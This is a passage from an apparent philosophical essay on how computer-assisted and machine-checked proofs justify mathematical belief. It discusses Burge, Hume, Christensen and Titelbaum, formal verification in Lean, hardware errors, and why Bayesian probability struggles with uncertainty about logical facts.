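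Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980) that Appel and Haken had done nothing philosophically new. Anyone who relies on a calculation has to believe that the method is sound, that the instructions express it correctly, that the person or machine follows them correctly, and that the reported result is the one obtained. On their view, mathematics has rested partly on experience for as long as people have calculated.

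Jackson's account of the large prime supports Tymoczko's second line. Engineers may prove things about the software and the design of the hardware, but a physical device runs the program, and a defect in the material or an electromagnetic pulse could make it malfunction. People trust the run because digital computers have been extremely reliable. Anyone who doubts a particular run can only run the program again, which is another physical experiment. Jackson then argues that mathematicians who accept this evidence should also accept primality tests that use random numbers, if the risk of error is as small.

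### Burge's reply

The philosopher Tyler Burge rejected Tymoczko's conclusion in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), and Duede and Davey defend his reply, which starts from memory. Suppose that a mathematician halfway through a long proof needs a smaller result, remembers proving it that morning, and uses it. According to Burge, she infers the result from the reasoning she remembers. If she were inferring it from the fact that she remembers it, published proofs would have to include premises about their authors' memories. It would also be odd to describe her remembering as an experiment on her brain, or to require her to test her memory before using the result.

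Burge calls memory a rational resource, something a person may rely on in reasoning. Eyesight is also one when someone uses it to read a proof. A thermometer isn't, because trusting it goes beyond reasoning. People may believe what a rational resource provides unless they have a reason not to, and this entitlement is a priori.

What could defeat a belief is different from what the belief rests on. If the mathematician learned that she had been feverish all morning, this empirical evidence would take away her entitlement to rely on the smaller result. It doesn't follow that the entitlement depended on evidence that she was well. Burge makes the same point about computers. If Appel and Haken had learned that their computer was malfunctioning, they would have lost their grounds for believing the theorem. But as long as they had no reason to suspect a malfunction, they did not need positive evidence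 that there was none.

Appel and Haken's computer counts as a rational resource because it carried out their method, only faster and without tiring. In principle, they could have said at any moment which arrangement it was working on and what it was doing with it. Duede and Davey call such a process mathematically transparent. For Burge, this separates the computer from someone like Simon, a genius whose explanations nobody can follow. Simon may have an excellent record, but it gives listeners only inductive grounds for trusting him, like those they have for trusting a good weather forecaster.

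### Objections to Burge

The comparison with memory is weakest where the argument needs the printout to preserve reasoning. The mathematician remembers reasoning that she did, but nobody did the reasoning in Appel and Haken's case, so the printout has none to preserve. Burge can answer that the computer did it for them, as an extension of their own abilities. But the dispute is mostly about whether a physical process counts as somebody's reasoning because it follows a method they understand, and the comparison with memory does not settle that.

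David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith (1997) and Anna-Sara Malmgren (2006) raised a related objection to Burge's general view, which also covers what people learn from each other's words. They argued that when someone learns a fact by being told it, perceiving what the speaker said is part of the justification. The same argument applies to reading a screen. The student with the calculator has no support for her belief apart from the fact that the display showed "even", whereas a reader who has followed a printed proof can forget that it was on paper and still have the steps.

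Her figures raise a further difficulty. She is 99% confident because the calculator is right 99 times in 100. If a thorough test showed that it is right 999 times in 1,000, her credence that Q is even should rise to 99.9%. The test would have given her positive empirical support, rather than just removing a reason for doubt that she had overlooked. Burge could say that his entitlement is a permission to believe and was never meant to set a degree of confidence. But then it can't determine how confident the student should be, which an agent who has to bet needs to know.

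Duede and Davey concede that people must test a computer before they can treat it as a device that does their reasoning for them, but they regard these tests as a precondition rather than part of the grounds for the theorem. Some experience is only a precondition, such as learning what "even" means. Tests of a machine seem different because their results bear directly on whether this particular display is correct.

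Kripke and Tymoczko therefore seem closer to the truth about why the student should believe the display. Burge is right that a proof can use a computed result without a premise about computers, and that people may trust a familiar machine without investigating it first. But the machine's reliability may still help justify the belief.

### Opaque programs and transparent checkers

Philosophers who accept Burge's account still have to say which machines it covers. Duede and Davey consider a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings adjusted by training. In their example, a mathematician trains one to classify graphs as four-colourable or not. It makes no errors on graphs outside its training examples, and it then classifies all of Appel and Haken's cases as four-colourable. Anyone can read the network's settings, but nobody can say by what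 method it reaches its answers. The network is therefore not transparent, and its output gives the mathematician only strong inductive grounds for accepting it.

An opaque program can still produce something that people can check. Duede and Davey mention a search in which a language model wrote programs that build cap sets. A cap set, in this case, is a collection of eight-digit strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three different strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. One of the programs built a cap set with 512 strings, beating the previous record of 496. Mathematicians checked the 512 strings, and that check gave them a priori knowledge that a cap set of that size exists.

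On this view, whether someone's grounds are a priori or inductive has little to do with how confident they should be. A network that errs once in a million cases deserves more trust than a transparent program on a calculator that errs once in a hundred. The grounds also depend on what the person knows about the machine. An engineer who knows how the calculator finds the parity of Q could have a priori grounds for believing the display, while the student, who has no idea how it works, has inductive ones, but both should be 99% confident.

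Duede and Davey's main proposal is for proofs too long for anyone to read. An opaque program can write its proof in a formal language, and a separate proof-checker can then check it line by line. The checker can be short and transparent even if the program that wrote the proof is neither. They argue that if the checker finds no error, its user knows a priori that the claim has a correct proof, and therefore that the claim is true.

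As with Peano Arithmetic, the last step assumes that whatever the system proves is true. Mathematicians' reasons for assuming this are just as good when a machine checks the proof.

Mathematicians now use checkers in this way. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that a printed version would be far too long for anyone to check. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical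 library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct a day after its release.

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepted the proof, and so did several checkers that other people had written independently. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times points out, but a bug in one checker is unlikely to occur in another written in a different programming language. Relying on separate checkers is sensible, and people treat instruments the same way. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, observe that computer-assisted proofs such as the four-colour theorem moved standards of proof towards those of the natural sciences, with code that others can rerun and extra data for catching errors.

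### Whether the checked statement is the intended one

A checker establishes a statement in a formal language, and that statement may differ from the one people had in mind. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which states that when n is greater than 2, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy

$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

Mathematicians who state Fermat's last theorem for natural numbers take those numbers to start at 1. If the formal version lets them start at 0, then 0³ + 5³ = 5³ is a counterexample, and a computer can correctly prove that the formal version is false.

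Lean has conventions that can change what a statement means. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looked for such faults in five collections of formal problems that researchers use to test theorem-proving programs. Its automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings across the various versions of these collections. Many warnings of this kind turn out to be harmless, but in 398 cases the tools also proved the fault, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem or by showing that its conditions contradict each other, which makes the theorem trivially true because it applies to nothing.

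Programs that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean make similar mistakes. A pilot study in *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of one such program's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning of the original.

DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, describe an early attempt to formalise quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers. No number satisfied the attempt's definition of "prime", so the finished proof showed only that the theorem holds for every member of an empty set. People usually guard against such mistakes by testing definitions on many examples, which makes a mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. DeDeo and Duede conclude that whether a formal proof corresponds to an informal one is an empirical question.

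Duede co-wrote both papers, and they are hard to combine. If matching the formal statement to the intended one is empirical, then a checker gives a priori knowledge of the formal statement at most, and knowing the intended theorem takes a further empirical step. The newer claim may go too far, though. A mathematician who tried to prove from the faulty definition that 7 is prime would have discovered the problem by reasoning alone. Judging what a definition implies is fallible, as all long reasoning is, but that does not make it empirical. What other people mean by a statement is partly an empirical question. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, quote the logician Jeremy Avigad, who describes competent mathematicians as coming to agree that a formal claim expresses a given theorem. One finds out whether they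 have agreed by asking them.

In practice the comparison is manageable because a statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*). The Riemann hypothesis was an especially favourable case because its formal statement in Mathlib, described by Loeffler and Stoll (2025) in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, predated any proof and so could not have been worded to suit one. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's definition exactly, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no unproved assumption had been added.

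Results that depend on a large literature are harder to check in this way. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a Lean proof that takes several published theorems as assumptions. If one of them were false as formalised, the main theorem might be true only because nothing satisfies its conditions. To test for this, the researchers had an AI agent spend several hours trying to prove a stronger result than they thought possible, or to refute one of the assumptions. It failed to prove the stronger result, but it found false claims in two of the published sources.

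The output of a short program leaves much less room for a mismatch. The formal statement needs the program's text, its input and the rules of the programming language. The rules are the most likely source of a mismatch, because the language may not work on a real machine as the proof assumes.

### From the proof to the screen

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that proving a program prints "even" does not guarantee that a computer running it will display "even". He distinguished the program as an abstract text, whose consequences follow from the rules of an ideal machine, from the program as a cause of what a physical machine does. Proof can settle what the abstract program outputs, but a claim about the physical machine also needs a premise such as "this chip adds correctly", which only experience can support.

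Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal that Fetzer's article was ill-informed and dangerous, and that it attacked a parody of their field. In their view, people who verify programs already knew that their proofs were not about physical hardware. That is a fair defence of the field, but it means they accepted Fetzer's main point.

The program that adds the whole numbers up to some limit shows how a correct proof can fail to predict what a machine will do. With a limit of a trillion, the proof shows that the program halts and prints "even". But if a computer stores the counter i in 32 bits, i cannot exceed 4,294,967,295. Adding one to that value returns i to 0, so i never passes a trillion and the computer never prints anything. The proof is still correct, because it is about a program whose numbers can be arbitrarily large.

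Programmers have made this mistake in practice. Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* contains a proof that a standard method for searching a sorted list is correct. The method finds the middle of a stretch of the list by adding the positions of its two ends and halving the sum. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported an error that had been in Java's version, which followed Bentley's, for about nine years. On lists of about a billion entries or more, the search fails because the sum becomes too large for the computer's number format and turns negative.

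Programmers can repair such a gap by proving things about the machine's actual arithmetic. They have also proved that particular compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's text into instructions for a chip, preserve the text's meaning. Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) tested eleven compilers on randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. In CompCert, a compiler with such a proof, they found errors only in parts that the proof did not cover. So proofs make the display more predictable, even though each one goes only as far as a description of the next level down.

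A flaw in a chip's design can make a computer's output wrong. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician who was adding up reciprocals of certain primes, noticed that a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor was giving inconsistent results. The chip used a built-in table to divide, and five entries that should have been 2 were 0. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that the flaw affected one in nine billion random divisions. Every chip with that design made the same errors, so repeating a calculation on another one would have seemed to confirm the wrong answer. J Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann later used a proof-checker to verify the division method of a rival processor from AMD.

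A chip can be faulty even if its design is good. Companies with very large numbers of computers have found individual processors that give wrong results without a crash or a warning. Engineers at Google (Hochschild and colleagues, 2021) reported a few faulty cores (the units of a processor that run programs) for every several thousand machines. Engineers at Facebook (Dixit and colleagues, 2021) traced some missing files to a core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. At Alibaba, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested more than a million processors and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 produced silent errors.

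That is about one processor in 2,800, but the risk to any one output is far smaller because a faulty core often goes wrong only for certain instructions and numbers, and sometimes only when it is hot. These errors also differ from chip to chip, unlike the Pentium's. Dozens of people rebuilt the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on their own computers without finding an error, according to unwire.hk, and a single faulty core cannot explain all of those results.

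The student needs less information to predict the display from a proof than to infer Q's parity from the display. To work out how confident the display should make her that Q is even, she needs a prior for Q. If she had a proof that Q is even, and no doubts about it, she should expect the calculator to show "even" with probability 0.99. For that she would need the calculator's error rate but no prior for Q, since she would already know its parity.

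If the calculator then showed "odd", she should conclude that it had made an error, much as Nicely blamed the Pentium. It would be different if her proof were her own long working, of a kind that she gets wrong one time in twenty. Her credence that Q is even would be 0.95 before she looked, and after seeing "odd" it should be

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

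She should then suspect her own working before she suspects the calculator.

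## Whether a proof followed in the head is also an observation

The student's figure for her own working, one mistake in twenty, comes from experience, just as the calculator's error rate does. This suggests an argument that all knowledge by proof is knowledge by observation. A brain is a physical device that sometimes goes wrong, and someone who finishes a proof has watched that device produce a result. She trusts it because its results have usually been right. By this argument, the calculator is another instrument of the same kind, and often a more reliable one.

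The argument goes back to David Hume's *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume accepted that the rules of mathematics are certain, but argued that the faculties people use to apply them are fallible. He described reason as a kind of cause whose natural effect is truth, though other causes can interfere with it. He concluded that anyone who relies on a proof should consider how often their reasoning has failed before, and that in this way "all knowledge degenerates into probability". Hume observed that mathematicians do not fully trust a new proof. Their confidence grows each time they go over it, and more when their friends and then other scholars approve of it.

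Hume gives another example, of merchants, who rarely trust a long account just because arithmetic is certain or the accountant is skilled. They also rely on how the accounts are set out. Hume probably had double-entry bookkeeping in mind, which records every payment once as a debit and once as a credit, so that most slips make the totals disagree.

Hume argued that the doubt about long accounts extends to additions as short as 3 + 3 = 6, because a long addition consists of short ones. If each short addition were certain, the total would be certain too, and nobody thinks that it is. This is correct as a point about credences, because if each of a finite number of steps has probability 1 of being right, so does the whole series. Anyone who doubts the whole must therefore have a little doubt about at least one step.

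### Where the regress fails

Hume then argued that a person's estimate of their own reliability is also a judgment, made by the same fallible faculties. They should therefore correct that estimate for the chance of error, then correct the correction, and so on without end. Hume argued that each correction reduces their confidence, until they have none left in anything.

He thought no one had ever sincerely believed this conclusion. After one or two rounds the thinking becomes strained and stops affecting belief, and he took this to show that belief depends more on feeling than on reasoning. Later philosophers criticized the argument harshly. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes David Stove calling it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius".

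One mistake is Hume's mathematical claim that no finite quantity can survive an endless series of reductions. It can if the reductions shrink quickly enough. If the student multiplies her confidence by 0.95, then 0.995, then 0.9995 and so on forever, it never falls below 0.94.

The more serious mistake is to assume that doubt about an estimate must lower it. Suppose the student is unsure whether she gets 3% or 7% of long calculations wrong, and thinks the two equally likely. The probability that her answer is right is then

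$$0.5 \times 0.97 + 0.5 \times 0.93 = 0.95$$

which is what it was when she was sure that the rate was 5%. Her estimate could be too low as easily as too high. If she has a reason to think it is too high, she should lower it, but the mere possibility of error gives her no such reason. So the regress fails after its first step. That first step, from certainty to a figure that takes account of her record, still stands.

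### A thousand steps

Even a very small error rate matters in a long proof. Suppose the student traces by hand the program that adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and has a 0.001 chance of a slip at each of the thousand steps. If the slips are independent of each other, the probability that no step is wrong is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Now suppose she checks her work and catches and corrects nine slips in ten. Each step then has a 0.0001 chance of still being wrong, and the probability that none is wrong rises to 0.9999^1000, or about 0.90. A second, independent check that is just as good would raise it to 0.99.

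The assumption of independence makes a very large difference here. Suppose instead that the student makes no slips on nine days in ten, but on the tenth day she is tired and has a 0.01 chance of a slip at each step. Her average rate is still 0.001 per step, but the probability of a faultless trace is now about 0.90 before any checking, because all her slips fall on the bad days. Dependence between checks, however, usually lowers this probability. Someone who misreads a line once may well misread it in the same way again, so her own second reading may catch far fewer than nine slips in ten, which is a good reason for Hume's mathematicians to show their proofs to friends.

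Her answer can be right even if her trace contains slips, so the probability that it is right is higher than 0.37. If each slip is as likely as not to change the parity of the total, a trace with one or more slips gives the right parity half the time, and she is right with probability 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.5, or about 0.68. A published proof can also contain a mistake and have a true conclusion. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879 and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it in 1890, but the theorem is true.

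### How confidence spreads through a proof

These calculations treat a proof as a chain that breaks if any link does. Most real proofs use the same claim in several places and reach some claims by more than one route. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, asked whether this could explain why mathematicians are so confident in long proofs. In *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, they gave a formula for the simplest case. If each step fails with probability ε, a single chain of 2k steps contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^(2k). If there are two independent arguments of k steps each, and either would do, the probability that both contain an error is

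$$\left(1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k\right)^2$$

With ten steps in each argument and an error rate of 0.001, the risk falls from about 1 in 50 to about 1 in 10,000.

They then turned to whole proofs. They took forty-eight proofs written in Coq, a proof-checking language similar to Lean, and drew each as a network in which every claim has a link to the claims it depends on. They cut off the larger ones at the first level of detail that gave more than 10,000 claims. They also made networks by hand from five texts written for people: Euclid's *Elements*, Apollonius's *Conics*, an algebra textbook by Herstein, Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's last theorem and a recent paper in group theory. (The earlier version had four, with Spinoza's *Ethics*, a work of philosophy laid out like geometry, in place of the textbook and the group theory paper.)

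The reader in their model is a simulation. At any moment it counts each claim as true or false, and it starts with a mild bias towards true. It picks a claim and compares it with its neighbours, which include both the claims that support it and the claims that it supports. If most of the neighbours have the opposite value, the reader changes its mind about the claim. Otherwise it changes its mind with probability

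$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{D}}$$

where ε is the error rate for a single step and D is the number of neighbours that agree with the claim's present value minus the number that disagree. Suppose ε is 0.01. If the neighbours are evenly split, the probability of a change is one half. If agreement leads by one it is 1 in 100, and if it leads by two it is about 1 in 9,800. The reader goes over each claim about ten times on average, and its degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time that it counts the claim as true.

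At an error rate of 1 in 100, the reader ended up with high confidence in every theorem. Some of the results were:

| Proof | Claims in the network | Final belief in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (Coq) | 28,984 | above 0.999 |
| Four-colour theorem (Coq) | 12,407 | 0.989 |
| Algorithm for greatest common divisors (Coq) | 10,792 | 0.932 |
| Euclid's *Elements* (Greek text) | 475 | above 0.999 |
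| Fermat's last theorem (Wiles's text) | 142 | 0.941 |

At this error rate, a simple chain of 142 steps would be free of errors with probability 0.24, and a chain of 475 steps with probability below 0.01. In the networks, belief rose sharply once the error rate fell to roughly 1 in 10. Physicists call such a jump a phase transition, and this model is a version of one they use for magnets. The influence of one claim on another fades with each step along a path, but the number of paths between them can grow fast enough to compensate. A chain has only one path, so the jump can't occur there. Wiles's text does less well than most because it often omits common lemmas, which removes many of the paths.

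The effect also depends on the balance between reasoning forwards from premises and backwards from conclusions. For the four-colour theorem, with forward steps right nine times in ten, greater trust in backward reasoning raised belief in the theorem until that trust reached about 0.99, after which belief fell. A reader who relies too much on whether the conclusion seems plausible will reject the whole proof after a passing doubt about it, however good the axioms are.

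No mathematicians took part in this study, so it shows only that confidence could arise in this way. Viteri and DeDeo say that a proof with a fatal error might produce the same certainty, and that testing this would require a collection of invalid proofs. The reader they model also takes one true premise as some support for a claim that needs two, which deduction does not permit. The study is therefore a good answer to the worry that confidence in a long proof must shrink to almost nothing, but it does not establish that mathematicians are entitled to their confidence. If people do come to trust proofs in this way, Hume was right about how they do it, because they judge a proof partly by whether its results fit what they already believe.

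### Making an inference and describing one

The argument that proof is really observation requires the student to be fallible and also to base her belief on two premises about herself: that she seems to have proved that Q is even, and that she is right 95% of the time when she seems to have proved something. But she still needs an inference to get from these premises to a credence of 0.95 that Q is even.

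Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) explains why this matters. Achilles presents two premises, A and B, from which a conclusion Z plainly follows. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet that Z follows from them, so Achilles adds a premise C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C, then asks why Z follows from A, B and C. Achilles adds D to say that it does, then E, and so on. When the dialogue ends, months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps and the Tortoise expects several million more.

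Achilles goes wrong by treating a rule of inference as one more premise. The student would make the same mistake if she required a premise about her reliability before each inference, because she would then need another before she could apply that premise. At some point she has to infer without one, and if she can do so from facts about her record, it is hard to see why she can't do so from the lines of a proof. She has to do this even when she uses the calculator. She got her figure of 0.99 by multiplying a prior by a likelihood, so even an observation gave her a belief about Q only with the help of reasoning she did without such a premise. Carroll's point is still compatible with Hume's first step, because she can make an inference without a premise about herself and later lose confidence in it when she learns that she often gets such inferences wrong.

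In lectures at Cambridge in 1939, Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a different reason for distinguishing calculation from observation. *A philosophy of mathematics* (2013) illustrates it with an experiment in which someone weighs some balls. If they weigh the same balls again and get a different reading, they can look for dust in the scales. They have still done the same experiment, because its description does not include the result. But if someone adds 3 to 3 and gets 7, they have failed to do the addition, because getting 6 is part of what it is to add 3 and 3.

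According to Hacker, in *Proof in mathematics*, Wittgenstein thought that mathematical statements often work as rules for describing things, not as descriptions. On this view, "3 + 3 = 6" is the standard by which we judge whether people have added correctly, not a prediction of what they will write down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein’s Philosophy of Mathematics* attributes to him the stronger claim that the path of a proof does not exist until somebody constructs it. Many mathematicians would reject that claim, but the distinction between calculation and experiment does not depend on it.

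The distinction is sound, but it applies to people and machines alike. A laptop with a faulty chip fails to run its program in the same sense that the person who gets 7 fails to add. The student can be wrong about whether her pencil marks amount to the calculation.

Reliability plays a different part in the proof than in the display. Christensen, in *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, recalls Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which comes from using reliable faculties, and reflective knowledge, which also involves thinking about those faculties. When the student traces the adding program, each line is about i and s, not about her. If she forgot her record of mistakes, she would still have the steps as her reasons, much as Burge's mathematician can use a remembered result without a premise about her memory. But if she forgot everything she knew about the calculator, the word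 "even" on its display would give her no reason to believe anything about Q.

She can still study her own reliability. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that if someone does proofs in their head and finds that they lead to conclusions already known to be true on other grounds, they have good evidence of being reliable at such proofs. Without those other grounds, she would be like a driver who reads the fuel gauge, concludes that the tank is as full as the gauge shows, and takes this agreement as evidence that the gauge is accurate.

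### The drugged coffee

Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, asks how evidence about one's own reliability should affect one's confidence in a logical truth. He imagines proving a fairly complex theorem, T, and checking the proof several times. He is extremely confident that T is true but would not bet his house against a nickel on it, because he has made mistakes before when balancing his checkbook. Let M be the claim that he has come to believe T falsely because of a mistake in his thinking. If M is true, T is false, so his credences in M and T can add up to at most 1. If he gives M a credence of 0.01, he can give T at most 0.99.

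Although a proof of T is also a proof that M is false, it does not seem to entitle him to dismiss M altogether. Christensen argues this with another case. He proves T after coffee with a friend, Jocko, and his palms are sweaty as he checks his work. A trusted colleague then tells him that Jocko has been putting a drug in people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of them prone to errors in reasoning, and the only sign most of them notice is sweaty palms. If his proof entitled him to dismiss M, he could ignore this warning too. That seems absurd even if he is one of the 1% who are immune and his proof is perfect, because he has no good reason to think so.

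The same problem affects an ideal reasoner who never makes mistakes but does not know everything. A perfect record up to now does not rule out a mistake in the next proof, so her evidence does not entitle her to be certain that she is infallible. Christensen finds that three reasonable demands conflict:

- Her beliefs should respect logic, which means being certain of T.
- Her beliefs about ordinary facts, including facts about her own reliability, should fit her evidence.
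- Her confidence in T should reflect how reliable she thinks her reasoning about it is.

If she meets any two of these, she fails the third. Christensen compares this to Murphy's Law, that whatever can go wrong will. If she might have made a mistake about T, her belief is already defective in some way, because she is either certain of T and ignores that possibility, or less than certain of a truth of logic. He concludes that certainty about logic is a real ideal that she sometimes has to balance against others.

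Christensen thinks that a person's confidence should depend on how well she reasons as well as on her record. Suppose Cherry reasons well and Kelly reasons badly, but they have the same evidence about their own abilities, and both become confident of the same claim. Christensen thinks Cherry's confidence is more rational because she reasoned well. A rule based only on how often people like them are right would not account for this difference.

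### The case for keeping a correct answer

In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Michael Titelbaum draws a much stronger conclusion from the value of good reasoning. The argument starts from the principle that nobody can rationally hold a belief while also believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose someone's situation requires belief A but also permits them to believe that A is forbidden. They can't rationally leave out A, so if they also believed that A is forbidden, they would hold the combination that the principle rules out. So nobody can rationally believe that a required belief is forbidden. Titelbaum extends this to the claim that any mistake about what rationality requires is itself a failure of rationality, at least when a person could discover the requirement by thought alone.

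He applies this to two people, Greg and Ben, who are equally good at arithmetic and know it. They work on the same problem, which is hard enough for a mistake to be possible but not so hard that a mistake would be excusable. Greg gets it right and Ben gets it wrong, and then they compare answers. Many philosophers think that both should suspend judgment. Titelbaum thinks that Greg should keep his answer:

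1. Suppose that Ben's disagreement should make Greg doubt his answer.
2. Then the disagreement of enough experts should make Greg believe the opposite answer.
3. The experts would tell Greg that the opposite answer follows from the original problem, and he should believe that too.
4. He would then have a false belief about what the problem required him to conclude, which by Titelbaum's thesis cannot be rational.
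5. So Ben's disagreement should not make Greg doubt his answer.

Many people will find it easier to reject the starting principle than to accept that Greg should ignore a thousand mathematicians. Christensen himself has since questioned such principles in *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*. Another objection is that Greg cannot tell that he is the one who got it right. Titelbaum replies that his view only covers what someone should do if they reasoned correctly, and that finding out whether they did is a separate task.

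That reply is harder to accept when the student has to bet on an answer. If she did the long working for 10,000 formulas and checked each answer on the calculator, they would disagree about 590 times, and she would be right in only 95 of those cases, or about 16%. On Titelbaum's view, she should keep her answer in those 95 cases, and in the other 495 she should never have held it. This may be a fair verdict on each piece of reasoning, and Titelbaum does describe his project as evaluating states of mind, not giving instructions. But all 590 cases look alike to her, so if she bets on her own working every time, she will lose about five bets in six.

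Christensen's view is therefore better for deciding how much to bet, but he admits that he can't yet turn it into a formal rule. Bayes' rule gives the 16% only if she starts with a credence of 0.95 that Q is even. Standard probability theory does not allow that, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and no evidence, including news of the drugged coffee, can lower it.

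## Why standard probability treats a report of a logical fact as no news

The proof of this takes only a few lines. Someone's credences are coherent if none is below 0, every truth of logic gets 1, and the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B whenever A and B contradict each other. It follows that nobody should be less confident of a statement than of anything that entails it. Now suppose that someone is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, and that a sentence S has a proof from some of them:

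1. Each of these axioms has credence 1, so its negation has credence 0.
2. The credence that at least one of them is false is no more than the sum of those zeros, so it is 0.
3. If S is false, at least one of the axioms is false, because S follows from them.
4. So the credence that S is false is also 0, and the credence in S is 1.

Standard probability assigns 1 to every sentence the axioms prove. By Sigma-1 completeness, this includes the correct statement of any halting program's output, whether or not anybody has run the program. Garrabrant and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* that if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. Only sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute can have a credence strictly between 0 and 1.

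Once S has credence 1, no report can move it. Let R be any report that the person thought possible. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(S \mid R) = \frac{P(S \text{ and } R)}{P(S \text{ and } R) + P(\text{not-}S \text{ and } R)} = \frac{P(S \text{ and } R)}{P(S \text{ and } R) + 0} = 1$$

The second term in the denominator is 0 because "S is false and R happened" can't be more credible than "S is false", which already has probability 0. A sentence that the axioms refute likewise starts at probability 0 and stays there.

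Suppose that Q is in fact even, and that an ideal reasoner borrows the student's calculator. Her credences look like this:

| Possibility | Before looking | After "even" | After "odd" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q is even, display shows "even" | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Q is even, display shows "odd" | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Q is odd, whatever the display shows | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the student, the ideal reasoner learns nothing about Q from the display. She learns whether the calculator worked this time, and she may also learn something about how reliable it is in general. If she thought it equally likely to err once in 100 times or once in 10, then a display of "odd", which she knows is wrong, should make her about 91% confident that it errs once in 10.

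So the student's move from 0.5 to 0.99 started from credences that violate the theory, whose only guidance for her is that she should have been certain already.

### A remote digit of pi

The statistician Leonard Savage, who had done much to establish the theory, raised this problem in 1967. In his example, someone has to bet money on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory, they would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any such allowance would lead to paradox but could not show it. Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reply from the same year, opens with Savage's example.

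Bruno de Finetti, another founder of the theory, meant probability to cover such cases. In a 1974 preface, quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, he wrote that it doesn't matter what the uncertainty is about, and that it may even concern something we could settle by computation or deduction if we were willing and able to make the effort. Yet his own theorems about betting are among the main reasons to think that such uncertainty is irrational.

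Computing one digit of pi is possible, but complete coherence is impossible for a computer or for anyone who reasons like one. Garrabrant and colleagues note in *Inductive Coherence* that no program can compute coherent credences for all the sentences of arithmetic. They describe such credences as what a reasoner might reach after thinking forever.

### The betting argument

The argument for certainty about logic assumes that credences commit people to bets. If the student's credence that Q is odd is 0.5, she should be willing to pay anything less than 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Q is odd. Since Q is even, if she buys that ticket from a bookmaker for 49 cents, she will lose her money in every possible world. Philosophers call a bet, or often a set of bets, that is bound to lose a Dutch book, and they usually regard credences that permit one as irrational.

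A second argument appeals to accuracy instead of money. Suppose the penalty for a credence is the square of its distance from the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. The student's credence of 0.5 that Q is even gets a penalty of 0.25, while a credence of 1 would get none. Because Q is even in every possible world, a credence of 1 is more accurate than hers in all of them.

Hacking saw that the betting argument depends on which possible worlds count. The bookmaker can be sure of a profit only by knowing that Q is even. Someone who knows yesterday's football results could likewise make a sure profit from a person who doesn't, and nobody thinks that person is irrational.

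Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, asks in which worlds an alternative must do better before it is irrational to pass it up. If only the actual world counted, every losing bet would be irrational. If all and only the worlds that are possible in Kripke's sense counted, it would be irrational not to know that Stokely Carmichael, the American civil rights leader, was the same man as Kwame Ture, since that is necessarily true. That standard is still too strict, because people learn such things from experience. Counting only the logically possible worlds looks like the same mistake, because the student can't yet tell which worlds those are.

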